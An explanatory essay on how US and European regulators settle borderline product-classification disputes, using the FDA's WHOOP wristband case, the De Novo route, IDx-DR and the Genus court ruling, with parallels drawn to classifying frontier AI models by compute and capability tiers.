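# How product regulators settle disputes over borderline classification, and lessons for AI

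## What is a borderline classification dispute?

Many regulators sort products into classes, or enter them on lists, and attach heavier duties to the higher classes. A pacemaker, unlike a tongue depressor, needs clinical evidence before it can be sold. Regulators call a product borderline when it could reasonably fall on either side of a legal boundary. A borderline classification dispute is a disagreement, usually between a maker and an authority, about where such a product belongs. These disputes arise over medical devices, the hazards of chemicals, goods that need an export licence and, more recently, AI models. Many regimes use self-classification, in which the maker decides the class first and an authority may correct it later.

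### A wristband near the boundary

In spring 2025 the US fitness-band maker WHOOP was selling a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the company in two meetings in May that the feature was a medical device and needed authorisation. WHOOP disagreed and kept selling it. In July the agency set out its case in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025).

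WHOOP relied on an exclusion in US device law for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA answered that a blood pressure reading is inherently linked to diagnosing high and low blood pressure, regardless of the label. It pointed to the blood pressure feature's gauge, which used green, yellow and orange to mark a target range, and to the company's remark that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. It also had evidence that people were using the WHOOP band to monitor their hypertension, which in its view showed that the disclaimers had little effect.

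A good deal of money and time depended on the classification. A wellness product needs no FDA review before sale. Devices fall into three classes, which *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) describes. Makers of class I devices generally just register their facilities. Class II devices typically go through a "510(k)" review, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), supported by clinical evidence. A new type of device that has not been classified starts in class III, but its maker can file a De Novo request for a lower class.

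| Where the product lands | Standard application fee | Average time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General wellness product | none | none |
| Device comparable to an existing one (510(k)) | $28,653 | 144 days |
| New type of device, class I or II (De Novo) | $191,020 | 248 days |
| Class III device (PMA, no advisory panel) | $636,732 | 320 days |

The fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026. Small businesses pay about a quarter as much. The times come from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and cover applications from fiscal year 2024, nearly all of which now have a decision. They include the days the FDA spends waiting for the company to answer questions. More recent approvals look slower. MedTech Dive (2026), a trade news site, reported analysts' averages of about 156 days for 510(k) clearances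 and 599 days for PMAs in the first half of 2026, though the PMA average covers only 23 approvals and a few outliers pulled it up.

Fees are a small part of the total cost. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, in which the average FDA-related cost was $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a PMA device. These figures are old and self-reported, so I would trust the gap between the two routes more than either number.

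In August 2025 WHOOP said it would not disable the feature, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to accept that a non-invasive wearable could show blood pressure and still count as a wellness product. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that this departed from the agency's 2025 position. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) lists the conditions. The maker must not intend the product for diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, or as a substitute for an authorised device. The product must not prompt specific clinical action, and it may show values that resemble clinical ones only if the maker has validated them.

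WHOOP changed its feature and its labelling, and in June 2026 the FDA closed the case with a short letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The FDA wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the modified feature, but it did not concede that the feature had never been a device. Under its wellness policy, the agency does not examine whether low-risk products of this kind are devices, so after eleven months it had still not answered the original question of whether the feature was one.

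### Three different questions

People who argue about classification are often arguing about different questions. One is whether a product falls under a regime at all, which was the main issue between WHOOP and the FDA. European device regulators call this "qualification" and treat it separately from the choice of class. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Borderline products* gives the example of tooth whitening. European authorities concluded that whitening has a cosmetic purpose, not a medical one, so whitening products are not medical devices and have no device class. In 2016 Norwegian authorities made sellers withdraw whitening products that carried the CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules) as medical devices. A product outside one regime can still fall under another, and the Norwegian agency sends makers of whitening products to the food safety authority,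 which handles cosmetics.

Even when everyone agrees that a product is a device, they may disagree about its class, because the classification rules leave room for judgement about how a device works or how much harm it could do. In Europe, the dispute is typically between the maker and a notified body, a private organisation authorised to check whether products meet EU rules. The national device regulator, known as the competent authority, then has to decide.

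A party to a dispute can also accept that the rules put a product in a given class but argue that the rules are out of date. Soft contact lenses, for example, spent years in class III in the United States. Those seeking a change had to show that the evidence no longer justified the burden of that class, not that an official had misread the rules. The FDA moved daily-wear lenses to class II in 1994, after a process that took nearly a decade by Rogers's account.

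Which evidence matters depends on the question in dispute. Under US law, a product's intended use determines whether it is a device, so the FDA spent most of its letter to WHOOP on the company's words and the feature's design. It raised safety near the end, as a fallback. The agency argued that even if WHOOP were right about the intended use, estimating blood pressure is not a low-risk function, and the wellness policy covers only low-risk products. Six months later the FDA changed that policy, which helped rescue a product that WHOOP had argued was already allowed under the old rules.

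### Four procedures and five points of comparison

Regulators have four main procedures for dealing with these questions.

- An advance ruling lets a maker ask the authority where a product belongs before selling it. In the United States a maker can put a written question to the FDA under section 513(g) of the device law, for a fee of $8,596. In Norway it can email the regulator a description of the product with a proposed class and the reasons for it.
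- An appeal lets a maker contest a classification that an authority, or a private reviewer such as a notified body, has already made.
- A route for new types of product deals with things that have no precedent. Rules that work by comparison with existing products have nothing to compare these with, and without a separate route they may end up in the highest class by default.
- Reclassification moves a product, or a whole type of product, to another class after its first classification. An authority may start it, or a maker may petition for it.

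In the letters the FDA has published, WHOOP and the agency used none of these formal procedures. They met, exchanged letters and waited, and the agency then revised its policy. A maker will use the formal procedures only if they offer something better than this informal approach.

Procedures can be compared on five points, the most basic of which is who decides. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency reminds makers that they are responsible for classifying their products and that the agency's role is to give guidance. The maker knows the product best but also has the most to gain from a low classification, so it matters a great deal who can overrule the maker and how that person would find out about a mistake.

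The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it can shift from one side to the other during a dispute. The FDA had to argue that WHOOP's feature was a device, and it based its case on a website, an article and a gauge. If WHOOP had then applied for authorisation, the company would have had to supply the evidence, and the feature would have stayed unauthorised until the FDA was satisfied.

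Official time targets can understate how long applicants wait. The FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting the time a company spends preparing answers. For fiscal year 2024, it did so for almost 99%. The average total wait was still 144 days, of which the FDA used about 75 and the applicant 69. Disputes outside a formal procedure may have no time target.

Interim status means the rules that apply to a product while its class is undecided or disputed. The FDA threatened WHOOP with seizure, an injunction and fines in a warning letter, but such a letter does not itself take a product off the market, and a month later the company was publicly refusing to switch the feature off. A maker gains from every week of delay if its product stays on sale during the dispute, but if the product has to come off the market, a slow authority can seriously harm a maker that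 turns out to be right. I suspect interim status affects both sides' behavior more than the formal rules of appeal do.

Finally, a result may bind later cases or only guide them. The FDA limited its closing letter to WHOOP's feature "as modified", so another company with a similar band can learn from the letter but cannot rely on it. European regulators publish common views on borderline products in a manual. These views are not legally binding either, although the Norwegian agency treats the entry on tooth whitening as final.

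### Two kinds of error

An authority can place a product too low or too high, and different people pay for the two mistakes.

If the class is too low, users bear most of the harm. The FDA described how this could happen with a blood pressure band. Someone with hypertension gets falsely low readings at home and feels reassured. A doctor then measures high pressure in the clinic but attributes it to nerves because the home readings look normal. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the mistake can go unnoticed and treatment comes late or not at all. Makers may also lose money in lawsuits. In the United States, premarket approval protects makers of class III devices from many injury claims under state law, but makers of class I devices have no such protection. Rogers argues that this liability pushes large firms to take more care after their products move down to class I, but has less effect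 on small firms, which can escape a big judgment through bankruptcy.

If a product's class is too high, the maker is harmed first, through fees, trials and delay. Other firms never enter the market, and some patients pay more or go without. Rogers tried to measure these wider effects by comparing device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not. After moves from class III to class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%. After moves from class II to class I, the number of new entrants rose by 72%, and prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

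Some of the percentages are calculated from a small base. Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed an earlier version of the study. In the slides, *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler put the increase after moves from class III to class II at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. Procedure prices barely changed after those moves.

Serious adverse events fell after device types moved from class II to class I. After moves from class III to class II, Rogers found a rise too small to distinguish from chance, and Fiedler described the results for that group as mixed and somewhat noisy. The safety results also need care because the FDA had picked these device types for a lower class, in many cases because they had few adverse events on record. The study is therefore decent evidence that authorities can leave mature products in too high a class, but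 much weaker evidence about new products. Rogers warns that moving a device type down early, while people are still discovering how it fails, can raise risk.

The two errors also differ in who complains. A maker that thinks its product's class is too high knows about the problem and has lawyers. The users of a product whose class is too low usually do not know that there was a decision to contest, and they have no role in most of the procedures above. A regulator that relies only on complaints will therefore learn mostly about products classed too high.

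### The AI terms

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single model can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with software tools, and few companies can afford to train one. A model can lose its frontier status within months, even if it hasn't changed, because more capable models are released.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is, for example, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

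training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it measures what went into a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its compute is above a set threshold, which lawmakers expected to adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

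A capability tier is a category of AI models, defined by what they can do, that requires certain safeguards. For instance, a developer might require stronger security for any model that can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Someone has to test a model to place it in a tier, but a test can miss abilities that appear only when users find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. According to the same passage of the European Commission's text, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. The FDA could work out WHOOP's intended use from a website and a coloured gauge, but an outsider who doubts a model's tier needs access to the model itself, and often to test results that only the developer holds.

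## How does the US classify a medical device that has no precedent?

A medical device with nothing like it on the US market starts in class III, because it has no existing type to join. The main way to move it to a lower class is a De Novo request. Its maker knows it is a device, whereas WHOOP and the FDA argued over whether a wristband feature was a medical device at all.

### Why a new device starts in class III

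US law divides medical devices into three classes, based on which controls would give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. General controls apply to devices in every class. *Integrated Devices*, an article on US device regulation, gives good manufacturing practice and registration as examples. Special controls are requirements that the FDA sets for one type of device, such as a performance standard or monitoring after sale. A device belongs in class I if general controls are enough, and in class II if it needs special controls as well. Class III is for devices that need individual approval because neither kind of control is enough. The classes are often described as low, moderate and high risk, but a device that could do serious harm can still be class II if the FDA knows which requirements would control that risk.

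Someone has to apply this test to each type of device. The FDA has classified about 1,700 types, according to *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024). A new device that fits one of these types can usually get the same class if its maker points to a predicate, an already marketed device of the same kind. The first predicates were the devices on sale when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA authority over devices.

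A new type of device has no predicate if nothing like it was on the market in 1976 and the FDA has not put anything like it in class I or II since. The 1976 system automatically places such devices in class III, and the FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) notes that this happens "regardless of the level of risk they pose". Class III therefore includes both devices that the FDA has judged too risky for the lower classes and devices that nobody has assessed yet. Only the unassessed devices can use the De Novo route.

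This default protects users from untested products being placed in too low a class, but it also gave makers a reason to play down what was new. Before there was an alternative, the maker of a simple but novel device could either pay for premarket approval or present it as much like an older one. Aboy and colleagues argue that makers tended to choose the second option however novel the device was, and also had reason to avoid large innovations. They don't measure how often this happened.

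### How the De Novo route opened up

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to spare the FDA and industry the expense of premarket approval for devices that did not need it. Before a maker could request a lower class, it had to file a 510(k) claiming substantial equivalence to an existing device, and the FDA had to reject that claim. The maker then had 30 days to make a De Novo request. Few makers used the route, which produced at most ten classifications a year until 2012, by Aboy and colleagues' count.

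In July 2012 Congress let makers apply directly for De Novo classification if they could find no predicate. The yearly count of these classifications passed 20 in 2013 and stayed above 20 through 2022, peaking at 40 in 2017, the year the FDA published detailed guidance. Of the 180 De Novo classifications between 2017 and August 2023, 97% came from direct requests. The law's effect is hard to separate from that of the guidance and of other causes of growth, such as the spread of medical software. Still, the earlier requirement to fail first seems to be a large part of why makers had stayed away.

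Two smaller changes followed. In 2016 Congress dropped the 30-day limit on requests from makers whose 510(k) submissions had failed. In October 2021 the FDA issued regulations on what a request must contain and how the agency assesses it. A maker can hold the agency to these regulations, whereas guidance binds neither side.

A maker can still take the older path of making a De Novo request after the FDA rejects its 510(k), provided the rejection was because the device had no predicate, had a new intended use, or used technology that raised different safety questions. A maker rejected only for poor performance data generally cannot, because the De Novo route is for devices that have nothing to be compared with.

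### A request, step by step

Before applying, a maker can ask the FDA for feedback through a "Pre-Submission", which is optional but strongly recommended by the agency. The maker describes the device, proposes a class and lists the searches it ran for a predicate. The maker can then ask whether the device qualifies for the De Novo route, whether any risks have been missed, and whether the planned studies would be good enough. With this feedback, a maker can avoid running the wrong trial.

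The request must describe the device and give reasons for the class the maker recommends. The maker must list the probable health risks it knows or reasonably should know about, and match each one with a control. It must also show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable harms. The maker bears the burden of proof throughout. In effect, the maker drafts the rules for its device's class, and the FDA decides whether they are adequate.

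The FDA then checks the file for completeness. Under its *Acceptance Review for De Novo Classification Requests* (2021), staff have 15 calendar days to go through a checklist. If they refuse the file, they must identify what is missing, and the maker has 180 days to supply it without paying a second fee. If they miss the 15-day deadline, the request goes forward automatically. Acceptance starts the main review and does not mean the evidence is sufficient. The FDA's device centre refused 30% of requests at the first attempt in fiscal year 2023, but under 7% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

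In the main review, FDA staff first look for an existing type that the maker may have overlooked. What they find determines what happens next:

- If there is a likely predicate, the FDA declines the request and the maker generally has to file a 510(k).
- If the FDA has already put that type in class III by regulation, or has approved a device of the same type through premarket approval, it also declines. The maker must then seek approval or ask for reclassification, a separate procedure.
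- If nothing matches, the review continues, and the FDA considers whether general or special controls would be enough.

If data are missing, the FDA can send the maker a letter asking for more. This pauses the FDA's review clock until the maker gives a complete answer. If the maker doesn't do so within 180 days, the FDA treats the classification request as withdrawn.

If the FDA grants the request, it issues a written order that places the device in class I or II and, for class II, sets out the special controls. The maker can start selling the device that day. Within 30 days of the decision, the FDA publishes the order in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The new device type then enters the Code of Federal Regulations, and its classification applies to every company that makes the same kind of product. From then on, another company can file a 510(k) with the first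 device as its predicate.

If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and the maker cannot sell it. The maker can gather more evidence and file a new request, or apply for premarket approval. Unlike WHOOP, a De Novo applicant that follows the rules cannot sell its device while the agency decides, which gives it a strong reason to answer the agency's questions.

Two companies may ask the FDA to classify the same new type of device at the same time, though the agency expects this to be rare. Once the FDA grants one request, that device becomes a predicate, and the agency declines the other request. The second company can reuse its file in a 510(k), but it has to meet special controls that the FDA drew up while reviewing a competitor's device.

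### How long it takes and how often it succeeds

The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide. The agency has also agreed with the device industry, which funds part of the reviews through fees, to aim for a decision within 150 "FDA days". The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* defines these as the calendar days on which an accepted request is under review at the agency. The FDA had to meet the goal for 70% of requests received in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. The target can rise to 80% for 2026 and 90% for 2027 if certain conditions for extra funding are met.

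The FDA decided 71 of the 72 requests it accepted from fiscal 2024 within its negotiated goal of 150 FDA days. It usually missed the shorter statutory deadline, since at least 60% of those decisions took 134 FDA days or more. The negotiated goal seems to have replaced the statutory deadline in practice.

| Fiscal year received | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests received | 96 | 78 | 68 |
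| Accepted for review | 83 | 72 | 62 |
| Granted | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Declined | 18 | 18 | 7 |
| Withdrawn or deleted | 28 | 25 | 15 |
| Still undecided | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average FDA days | 131 | 121 | 132 |
| Average company days | 139 | 126 | 146 |
| Average total days | 270 | 248 | 278 |

These are the FDA's figures for its device centre as of 30 June 2026. The averages cover decided requests only, including those that companies withdrew.

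Both sides tend to use all the time they have. Among requests from fiscal 2023, about two-fifths of decisions came between day 148 and day 150 on the FDA's clock. Many companies took about 180 days to respond, the maximum allowed. Together, these periods add up to 330 days, and in each of the three years about a fifth of decisions took roughly that long or longer. A shorter limit for either side would probably speed up decisions, but it might also lead to more refusals.

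The average time to a decision has varied widely from year to year. When the FDA compares the years at the same stage of completion, the average total time to a decision was 651 days for requests from fiscal 2009, 186 for 2013, 369 for 2021 and 277 for 2025. A typical year has fewer than 100 requests, so a few slow cases can shift the average. Individual cases vary even more, and Aboy and colleagues found decision times from under a month to more than 30 months. Two of the fastest decisions, at 28 and 33 days, were for heart-rhythm features on the Apple Watch.

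The FDA granted 45% of accepted requests from fiscal 2023 and 40% of those from 2024. The rate for 2025 is 56% so far, but could end up anywhere from 45% to 65% depending on the 12 open cases. The FDA declines a request if the device is too dangerous for class II, but also if it finds a predicate or if data are missing. Its published totals don't separate these reasons, so they don't show how many of the declined devices were too dangerous.

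Fewer devices reach the market through De Novo than through either alternative. Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities* counted 27 De Novo authorisations in 2025, compared with 3,238 510(k)s and 41 original premarket approvals. De Novo has more influence than its count suggests, because each grant creates a device type and later devices of that type can use the 510(k) route.

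The next agreement would change the end of the process. The FDA's draft *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032* commits the agency to deciding 90% of De Novo requests within 150 FDA days. Before a final refusal, a "not grantable" letter would tell the company what stands in the way. Once the company replied, the FDA would aim to decide within 75 days, or 90 at the latest. The FDA and the company would also meet in the first 30 FDA days unless both agreed not to. These terms are not final, and Congress has until the end of September 2027 to pass the legislation, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA would also have to meet these goals after losing thousands of staff in 2025.

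### IDx-DR, the eye screening software

In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route for IDx-DR, a program that screens adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A doctor uploads photographs from a Topcon NW400 retinal camera to a server that runs the software. If the images are good enough, the program checks them for more than mild retinopathy. It recommends seeing an eye specialist if it detects this, and another screening in 12 months if it doesn't. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* describes IDx-DR as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

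A wrong result could therefore reach the patient without an eye specialist having looked at the picture. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reported that the FDA reviewed data from a trial with 900 patients. The agency concluded that special controls would be enough, so the software did not have to stay in class III. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*, the FDA received IDx's direct request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, 89 days later. That is well within the 120-day deadline and about a third of the recent average.

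The order created a class II type called "retinal diagnostic software device". According to Innolitics, a consultancy that reproduces FDA device files, the regulation covers prescription software that uses an adaptive algorithm to evaluate images of the eye and screen for retinal diseases or conditions. The special controls first require a maker to document the software, based on a comprehensive hazard analysis. IDx fully described its software's technical parameters, including the algorithms. A maker must also describe its performance testing, including the patients and the clinical environment. The environment matters because software that works on photographs from a specialist clinic may do worse on those a nurse takes in a family practice.

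The definition is much broader than the product. It mentions neither diabetes nor the Topcon camera, so software for another retinal disease could fall within the type. To be cleared, that software would still have to be shown to be substantially equivalent to a predicate. How broadly the FDA writes such a definition partly determines how many later products can benefit. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* gives the first AI device for digital pathology as another example of a broad definition. The FDA's definition of that type covers software that points out clinically important areas of an image, and it is not limited to one disease.

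In November 2022, Aeye Health obtained a 510(k) clearance for software in the same class as IDx-DR. Both products look for more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes, and both use the same model of camera. Aeye's file at Innolitics includes a study in which novice operators used the system successfully. BioCentury had noted in 2018 that IDx-DR could serve as a predicate for products of this kind.

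IDx-DR's maker, by then called Digital Diagnostics, also used the class. It filed a 510(k) for version 2.3 of the software, and by Innolitics' count the clearance took 269 days. That was about three times as long as the original took, even though the 510(k) route is supposed to be quicker. One case is not enough to judge the route's usual speed, but it shows that a company whose device led to a new class is not exempt from later reviews.

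### What it costs to go first

The first company usually waits longer and pays a De Novo fee nearly seven times the 510(k) fee. Aboy and colleagues found that De Novo decisions took an average of 338 days for devices that reached the market between 1997 and 2023. Over a similar period, the average was 150 days for 510(k)s and 399 for premarket approvals. These figures exclude failed requests and include the slow early years, so they are not directly comparable with the FDA's recent averages.

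The first company also has to produce the evidence that a new type of device can be safe and effective. Competitors can then file 510(k)s, often without clinical data of their own. Aboy and colleagues compare these competitors to makers of generic drugs, but note that the company behind a new drug gets a period of market exclusivity for its clinical data, while a De Novo applicant gets none. They suggest this could discourage companies from applying, especially in software, where rivals can copy an idea quickly and cheaply.

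Apple's experience only partly fits the argument. Five later 510(k)s used its heart-rhythm software as a predicate, but three were Apple's own, and Samsung and Fitbit filed one each. A pioneer can also reuse the new class for its later products, and it may benefit from special controls written with its first product in mind. Patents can keep imitators out as well.

Ariel Stern studied pioneering device companies in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). According to *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, Stern distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Technological uncertainty arises when neither the company nor the regulator fully understands how a new product works in the body, and the company cannot tell how the regulator will see it. The other kind concerns the application, and arises when nobody has specified what it should contain or how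 the regulator will judge the trials.

A De Novo grant mostly reduces uncertainty about what the FDA will require of later applicants. They can read the special controls, and since 2010 the FDA has released summaries of the evidence behind its decisions. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries* explains that other makers can use these summaries to see what kind of information they will need. A grant does less to reduce technological uncertainty, because a later device may use a different algorithm that fails in different ways.

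Stern's 2017 results concern high-risk devices, not the De Novo route. Follow-on high-risk devices also need premarket approval, so a pioneer and a follower file the same kind of application, and any difference in their approval times is evidence about the effect of being first. A De Novo pioneer and its followers file different applications with different deadlines, so part of the gap between 338 and 150 days comes from the design of the two routes. Neither comparison shows how many companies were put off by the burden of going first, since those companies never filed anything.

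### Changes after authorisation

A class order describes a type of device, but the FDA reviews a particular version of a product, and software makers often release new versions. If every significant change needed a new 510(k), a company might leave a known weakness in place for months to avoid the paperwork.

In its De Novo file, which Innolitics summarises, IDx gave the FDA a protocol for limiting the risk of changes to the algorithm and committed to making future improvements within a consistent, medically relevant framework. Version 2.3 still went through its own 510(k).

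The maker can also include a predetermined change control plan in its application, setting out which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be good enough. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without a new application for each one, as long as it stays within the plan. For eye screening software, a plan might cover retraining the algorithm on more photographs, provided the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of test images.

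The plan works only for changes that someone can describe beforehand. A maker can write a test for whether its software still detects retinopathy, but not for a behaviour that neither it nor the FDA has thought of. Retraining could improve the average result but make the software worse for a small group of patients whom the test images barely represent. The new version would still pass the test, so the plan would authorise it. Conditions can also change while the software stays the same, for instance when clinics buy different cameras or start screening younger patients.

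A new use is a clearer case. Suppose the maker of a retinopathy program finds that it can also estimate a patient's risk of stroke from the same photographs. A plan for improving retinopathy screening would not cover that claim, however well the software performed. The maker would need a new authorisation, and if no device with that use was on the market, it would have to go through the De Novo process again.

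## How is a US device classification contested or changed?

A maker that has found a new use for its product may not know which class the product belongs in, or even whether it is a device. It can ask the FDA before it applies for anything. If it disagrees with a decision, it can appeal inside the agency and then go to court. The FDA can also move a device type to another class, which changes the duties of every company that makes it.

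### Asking before selling

Under section 513(g), anyone can pay a fee and ask the FDA in writing which class a device is in, if any, and which requirements apply. The agency has 60 days to answer. Its answer is an opinion based on the maker's description of the product and does not bind the FDA. The maker still needs any clearance or approval the class requires.

In FDA Law Blog's *To 513(g) or not to 513(g)?* (2024), lawyers call a 513(g) request one of the less used ways to get an answer, "and for good reason". A maker can often find what it needs for free in the FDA's databases of classified and authorised devices. An unwelcome reply is also awkward, because once the FDA has told a maker in writing that its product is a device, the maker can hardly claim it didn't know.

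Makers of products that fall between device and drug can get a binding decision by filing a Request for Designation with the FDA's Office of Combination Products. The office decides whether the product is a drug, a device, a biological product or a combination of these, and which part of the agency will review it. It assigns a combination according to its "primary mode of action", the action that contributes most to the intended treatment. A drug-coated stent, for example, goes to the device centre because its main action is to hold an artery open.

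The request can run to 15 pages, and the office has 60 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the recommendation of the sponsor (the company making the request) becomes the designation, as FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025) explains. FindLaw reproduces the regulation behind this rule. Few deadlines in device law have such a strong consequence. The FDA misses its 120-day statutory deadline for most De Novo requests, for example, and the applicants wait. The agency has some control over the timing of a designation, because the 60 days start only once it has accepted the request for filing.

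A sponsor can first seek feedback through a Pre-Request for Designation, which has no page limit. The office aims to reply within 60 days, but FDA's *How to Prepare a Pre-Request for Designation (Pre-RFD)* (2025) describes the feedback as informal and non-binding. The sponsor can use the feedback to decide whether to file a formal request and how to frame one.

The FDA gives a sponsor that disagrees with a designation 15 days to ask the same office to reconsider. Appeals above that level can be slow. According to BioWorld's *EBG petitions FDA to limit term of review of combo product appeals*, the lawyer James Boiani alleged that one had been pending for 18 months and proposed a 60-day limit for such appeals.

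### Appeals inside the FDA

Most disputes about a device's class reach the FDA as part of an application. The agency might find, for example, that a device in a 510(k) is not substantially equivalent to its predicate, which leaves the device in class III. The maker can then ask for supervisory review, in which a more senior official reconsiders the decision. The maker has 30 days to ask for review of the most important types of decision, including those on 510(k)s and premarket approvals.

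The FDA then has 45 days to answer. If the maker wants a meeting, the agency must hold it within 30 days of the request and decide within another 30, so one round of review takes at most about three months from the original decision. In 2019 the FDA wrote binding deadlines for these reviews into its regulations.

A device maker normally appeals one level at a time, starting with the immediate supervisor of whoever made the decision. RAPS's *CDRH Finalizes Appeals Process Guidance* reports that the FDA may skip levels if public health requires a quick decision. The senior official hearing the appeal works from the existing file. If the maker brings new evidence, the case goes back to the original reviewers, so an appeal is more useful to a maker that thinks the FDA misread its data than to one that needs to add data.

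The deadlines don't apply when the FDA refers a case to outside experts. For scientific disagreements, it can call on the Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel, an advisory committee. The panel hears both sides and makes a recommendation, but the FDA makes the decision.

There are few public figures on how many makers appeal or how many win, so it is hard to say whether supervisors often overrule their staff. The FDA would rather avoid appeals. In *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes*, it advises makers that the most effective way to resolve a dispute is to reach agreement before the agency decides. This advice is sensible, but it also means that much of the arguing happens in meetings that leave little public record.

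### Genus: can the FDA treat a device as a drug?

Genus Medical Technologies went to court over the classification of its product Vanilla SilQ, a barium sulfate liquid that patients drink before an X-ray so that the gut shows up on the image. The case began when the FDA sent Genus a warning letter in 2017 and then designated the product a drug, according to Midpage's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC* (2021). Genus said that getting the product cleared as a device would cost about $60,000, while getting it approved as a drug would cost about $500,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genus Scores Win in FDA Battle Over Classification of Product* (2021).

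US law defines a drug broadly, as an article for diagnosing or treating disease. The definition of a device overlaps with this but is narrower, because a device must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action or metabolism in the body. The FDA accepted that Vanilla SilQ, a contrast agent, appeared to be a device, but argued that it was also a drug, that the overlap let the agency choose which way to classify it, and that the agency regulated all contrast agents as drugs for consistency.

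Genus won in the district court in 2019 and in the federal appeals court in Washington in April 2021. The appeals judges noted that the FDA's argument would have let it regulate any device as a drug, however low the risk. According to Justia's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), they thought it made little sense for Congress to build elaborate regulatory systems matched to different levels of risk and then let the agency bypass them. The FDA must therefore regulate a product that meets the device definition as a device, unless Congress has provided otherwise.

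The ruling affected many products besides Genus's. That August, Craven (2021) reported in *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices* that the agency was preparing to move some approved drugs to device status. In December 2022, Congress declared contrast agents to be drugs, which is how the FDA had wanted to classify Genus's product. The limit Genus established on the FDA's power still protects other makers.

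### WHOOP and the change of guidance

WHOOP fought its dispute over the blood pressure feature mostly in public, though it had also put its case to the FDA in a letter on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the warning letter. Besides arguing about intended use, the FDA cited the precedent that it had already cleared other blood pressure products as devices even though their labels did not mention hypertension. The FDA also quoted the phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights" from WHOOP's website.

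WHOOP argued in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that the FDA was going against the 21st Century Cures Act, the 2016 law that created the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. In a second statement, WHOOP compared the feature to tracking breathing rate. Users calibrate the band once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, and it estimates their blood pressure each morning from signals recorded during sleep. WHOOP said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions, and that the FDA had not questioned its accuracy. The FDA had warned that a false reading could cause harm, but had offered no evidence that WHOOP's readings were false.

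In *WHOOP, There It Is*, the consultant Blythe Karow (2026) criticized both sides. She argued that if a measurement counts as medical whenever doctors use it for diagnosis, bathroom scales are medical devices, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. She also objected that the FDA had given no details of how many people were using the band to monitor hypertension. But she thought WHOOP had weakened its own case by selling the blood pressure feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that the FDA had cleared as medical devices, and by refusing to change its marketing when talks began. WHOOP called clearance unnecessary, while its competitors Aktiia and Apple obtained it for products related to blood pressure.

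WHOOP also took its complaint to the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Karow expected this to fail and later admitted being wrong. The timing is consistent with the lobbying having worked, but nothing in the FDA's letters or guidance shows that it caused the change.

FDA's new policy, *General Wellness* (2026), came out on 6 January. It gives the example of a wristband that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess activity and recovery. If the band meets the conditions for a wellness product, its maker may show ranges and trends, and may suggest that a user see a health professional, provided it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The maker may not call the band "medical grade".

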